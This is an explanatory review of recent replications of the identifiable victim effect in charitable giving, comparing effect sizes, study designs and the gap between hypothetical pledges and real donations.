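Maier and colleagues reanalyzed old studies and, in the same paper, repeated Studies 1 and 3 of *Sympathy and callousness*, which compared Rokia with famine statistics. As in the original studies, they tried to make people think harder either by giving them a short lesson about the effect or by adding statistics to Rokia's story. The donations were hypothetical, whereas the original participants had just earned five real dollar bills. Maier and colleagues call their experiment a far replication, meaning it differs from the original in ways that could matter.

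They found no effect of identification. Their measure was partial eta squared, the share of the variation in gifts that a factor accounts for, leaving out whatever the other factors explain:

ηp² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The estimated partial eta squared was .000, with a 95% interval from .000 to .003. With two equal groups, partial eta squared is about r², so the upper limit corresponds to an r of about .055, or d ≈ 0.11. The original gap between Rokia and the statistics, d ≈ 0.9, would be about .17 on this scale. The new result is therefore incompatible with an effect close to the original size. It is compatible with Lee and Feeley's average r of .05, which corresponds to a partial eta squared of about .0025, just inside the interval.

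Maier and colleagues also found no support for debiasing, the idea that a lesson or added statistics would reduce favoritism toward Rokia. This result was almost inevitable, because their participants showed no such favoritism in the first place.

They suggest describing the phenomenon as scope insensitivity instead, because people gave about the same to one girl as to millions of people. But a donor could reasonably give the same in both cases, since five dollars buys the same amount of food whether a country has one hungry child or three million.

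### One sick child or eight, with 1,835 people

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of both identification and number in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. They repeated Kogut and Ritov's Study 2 with materials that Kogut and Ritov supplied. They analyzed responses from 1,835 of the 2,003 Americans who completed the online survey in 2019. Participants read that either one child or eight children would die unless donors raised $500,000 for a new drug. They then imagined that they had just earned $5 and chose how many whole dollars to give.

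The experiment had eight conditions. Four matched the original design, and the other four added the children's nationality. The average gifts were:

| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | $2.85 | $2.70 |
| Name, age and picture | $2.75 | $2.72 |
| Name, age and picture, described as American | $2.94 | $2.80 |
| Russian name, age and picture, described as Russian | $2.58 | $2.22 |

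In the first two rows, which reproduce the original 2 × 2 design, identification, number and their interaction had no detectable effect. The interaction accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original study and practically none here. Even in the most favorable version, a single American child with a name and a face received only nine cents more than a single unidentified child.

Giving the same amount to one child as to a group is harder to defend here than in the famine appeals, because the drug cost $500,000 in total whether it saved one child or eight. Each dollar given to the group therefore did eight times as much good, which makes this result better evidence of scope insensitivity than the Rokia replication.

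Participants gave less to identified Russian children than to identified American children (d = −0.24) or unidentified children (d = −0.19). They also reported less distress and sympathy for the identified Russian children. Some details that identify a victim, such as nationality, can reduce giving.

Majumder and colleagues recognized that the $5 limit might have hidden an effect. About 36% of people who read about identified American children gave the full $5, and some might have given more if they could. Kogut and Ritov had let students name any amount. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because an effect of nationality still appeared on the same scale. Ratings of distress and sympathy, which had no dollar limit, also showed no effect of simply identifying the children.

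The team had also slightly distorted the original photographs, which may have made the children less vivid, and had tested online workers in the United States, who may respond differently from students in Jerusalem. Either change could have weakened the effect. But if the effect depends on particular photographs or one group of students, charities elsewhere have little reason to rely on it.

Gilad Feldman of the University of Hong Kong is the senior author of both replications, and Maier commented on a draft of the second. Evidence from other teams would be useful because researchers who work together tend to make similar choices about samples and measures. Majumder and colleagues published their data, analysis code and materials, so others can check their work.

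### What if both appeals tell the same kind of story?

Hart, Lane and Chinn, at the University of Michigan, had already reported similar results in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018). They point out that the two appeals in the Rokia experiment differed in several unintended ways. Only Rokia's had a photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help. The statistics also covered adults, while Rokia was a child.

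In their second study, Hart and colleagues gave 1,085 Americans nearly the same story about hunger. One version was about Rokia, and the other was about "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version appeared with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. The researchers told participants they were in a draw for $50 and asked how much they would donate if they won. Participants offered $7.89 on average, and neither the wording nor the image made a significant difference.

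This could mean that the storytelling, rather than Rokia, had attracted the larger gifts in the original experiment. But Hart and colleagues also replaced cash in hand with a possible prize, so it's unclear which change removed the gap. Their first study, with 924 people, also found no difference in gifts between appeals for one single mother, five, millions, or one together with the millions.

### Stronger feelings, but no larger gifts

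Identifying a victim may affect people's emotions without affecting their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants in total. Four of the studies varied whether a victim was identified. In the first three studies, participants imagined that a kindergarten had asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Some saw a picture of one child, and in the second and third studies some also read about her life.

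In the third study, people who saw the picture were also asked to vividly imagine a child with no presents. Their distress was 4.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.88 without identification. Pledges did not differ significantly.

In the fourth study, identification even appeared to backfire. Moche and colleagues used a letter from the parents of a girl with cancer, which had produced the effect in an earlier experiment. People who read it pledged $55.51 on average, compared with $70.70 among those who read about the hospital's work. The letter caused more distress, as intended. But the girl had already died and the money was for 20 other children, so readers could be moved by her story and still see no way to help her.

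The kindergarten studies have a milder version of this problem, because the money always went to all 20 children, even when donors saw only one. They test whether a face helps an appeal for a group, which is a common format in fundraising. They provide less evidence about appeals for a single identified victim, where Lee and Feeley found the strongest effect.

Converting the main results to d makes them easier to compare. A positive d means the identified victim or the appeal with a picture received more.

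| Study | Comparison | Estimated d | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Rokia or famine statistics | near 0 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| Majumder and colleagues | One identified child or one unidentified child | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Hart and colleagues, Study 2 | Rokia or girls across Kenya | near 0 | −0.12 to 0.12 |
| Moche and colleagues, Study 1 | Appeal for 20 children, with or without a picture of one | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

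None of these intervals includes 0.20, Lee and Feeley's average effect for a single victim. The first three include their overall average of 0.10, so those three studies don't rule out an effect that small.

### Comparing the projects directly

All the experiments in the table used separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one appeal. This should favor the identifiable victim effect, because a name and a face can arouse sympathy on their own, whereas people find it hard to judge whether three patients is a lot without a comparison. In joint evaluation, where people see both options, the number becomes easier to judge. People can also justify a choice more easily by the number of lives saved than by knowing someone's name.

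Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, tested this reasoning across ten studies with 9,187 people. Two of the studies concerned identification, one with child cancer patients and one with COVID-19 patients. Some comparisons were between three identified patients and three unidentified ones. Others were between one identified patient and three unidentified ones, so favoring the identified patient meant saving fewer people. Participants either rated the projects and divided resources between them or chose one.

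People preferred saving fewer patients now to saving more in the future, but they did not prefer saving fewer identified lives to saving more statistical ones. Erlandsson interprets this to mean that people are willing to defend a preference for present patients, but not one for patients whose names they know. Identifying a victim might therefore help an appeal that arrives alone in the mail, even if it would not help the same appeal on a website that lists many causes.

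### Pledges and real donations

Most of these recent studies used hypothetical donations. Critics can reasonably object that sympathy for Rokia might matter only when people give real money. Moche and colleagues call their reliance on pledges an important limitation. Because participants could name any sum, a few very large pledges also made the averages very noisy.

This objection is strongest against Maier and colleagues, because the original Rokia experiment used cash. It doesn't explain Majumder and colleagues' result, since Kogut and Ritov's Study 2 was hypothetical too. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis also doesn't show that real money makes a significant difference to the effect.

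Other changes to an appeal can also strongly affect pledges. In the first of Moche and colleagues' studies, some people first said how much they would give to one child and then to all 20. This technique, called unit asking, raised the average pledge for the 20 children from $47.09 to $89.92. Its inventors had also found that it worked with real donations in a field experiment. An effect found with hypothetical pledges can therefore hold with real money, though this may not be true of every effect.

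Pledges sometimes show a stronger effect than real donations do. Majumder and colleagues list a Swedish sample in which the number of victims seemed to affect how much people said they would give, but not how much they gave.

Lesner and Rasmussen's mail experiment avoids the problem because the donations were real, and it found no advantage for the letter about an identifiable victim. But people can throw away a letter unopened. If only a quarter of recipients read it, the measured difference in average gifts would be a quarter of the effect on readers. The experiment is good evidence that changing the letter made no large difference to that charity's income, but weaker evidence about how readers respond to a victim's story.

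Meier's *Compassion for All* (2025) concluded that real online donations contradict compassion fade, but that doesn't settle whether naming a single victim raises donations.

Repeating the Rokia experiment with cash would be the obvious next step. FORRT's atlas lists only one replication of it, by Maier and colleagues. Two groups of about 390 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20, and paying each person $5 would cost less than $4,000.

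### When the direction depends on the appeal

Almost all of these experiments used one or two appeals. The 2026 preprint *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* describes an online game that varied many features of the choice at once. About 257,000 people in 203 countries made more than 2.7 million decisions about who should receive help. The effect of identifying a victim varied considerably with the material and often reversed direction.

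If that pattern is right, a large sample of people isn't enough to establish the average effect. Suppose the true effect averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.15 from one appeal to another. An experiment with a single appeal could then find a real difference of 0.15 in either direction, however many people took part. Using nine appeals would reduce this source of error to 0.15 / √9 = 0.05. Failed replications have the same limitation, since a study in which 1,835 people read about one drug for sick children can't show what would happen with every kind of appeal.

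The game has serious weaknesses too, as the philanthropy researcher René Bekkers explained in a June 2026 review, *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*. Many players came from a website of moral dilemmas, so they were probably unusually interested in such choices. Only 18,820 decisions, about 0.7% of the total, came from the first three weeks, when players had a chance of winning money. Bekkers recommended comparing those decisions with the later ones to see whether incentives changed the results.

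Self-selection makes the game a poor guide to how generous people are on average. It is a weaker explanation for why the effect reversed between scenarios, because all the players came from the same pool. Another, more relevant criticism from Bekkers is that the scenarios didn't specify how badly each recipient needed help, and that some compared helping one person directly with helping several through a charity. Players may have been responding to their guesses about need, or to their trust in the charity, rather than to identification.

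Recent positive results also suggest that the effect depends on circumstances. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a positive mood did not. This pattern could help explain the mixed results, but it needs an independent test.

None of these studies repeated Small and Loewenstein's experiments, which is an important gap because those are the purest test of identification. Their field experiment found d ≈ 0.26. A repeat would need about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, or about 930 if the true effect were half as large.
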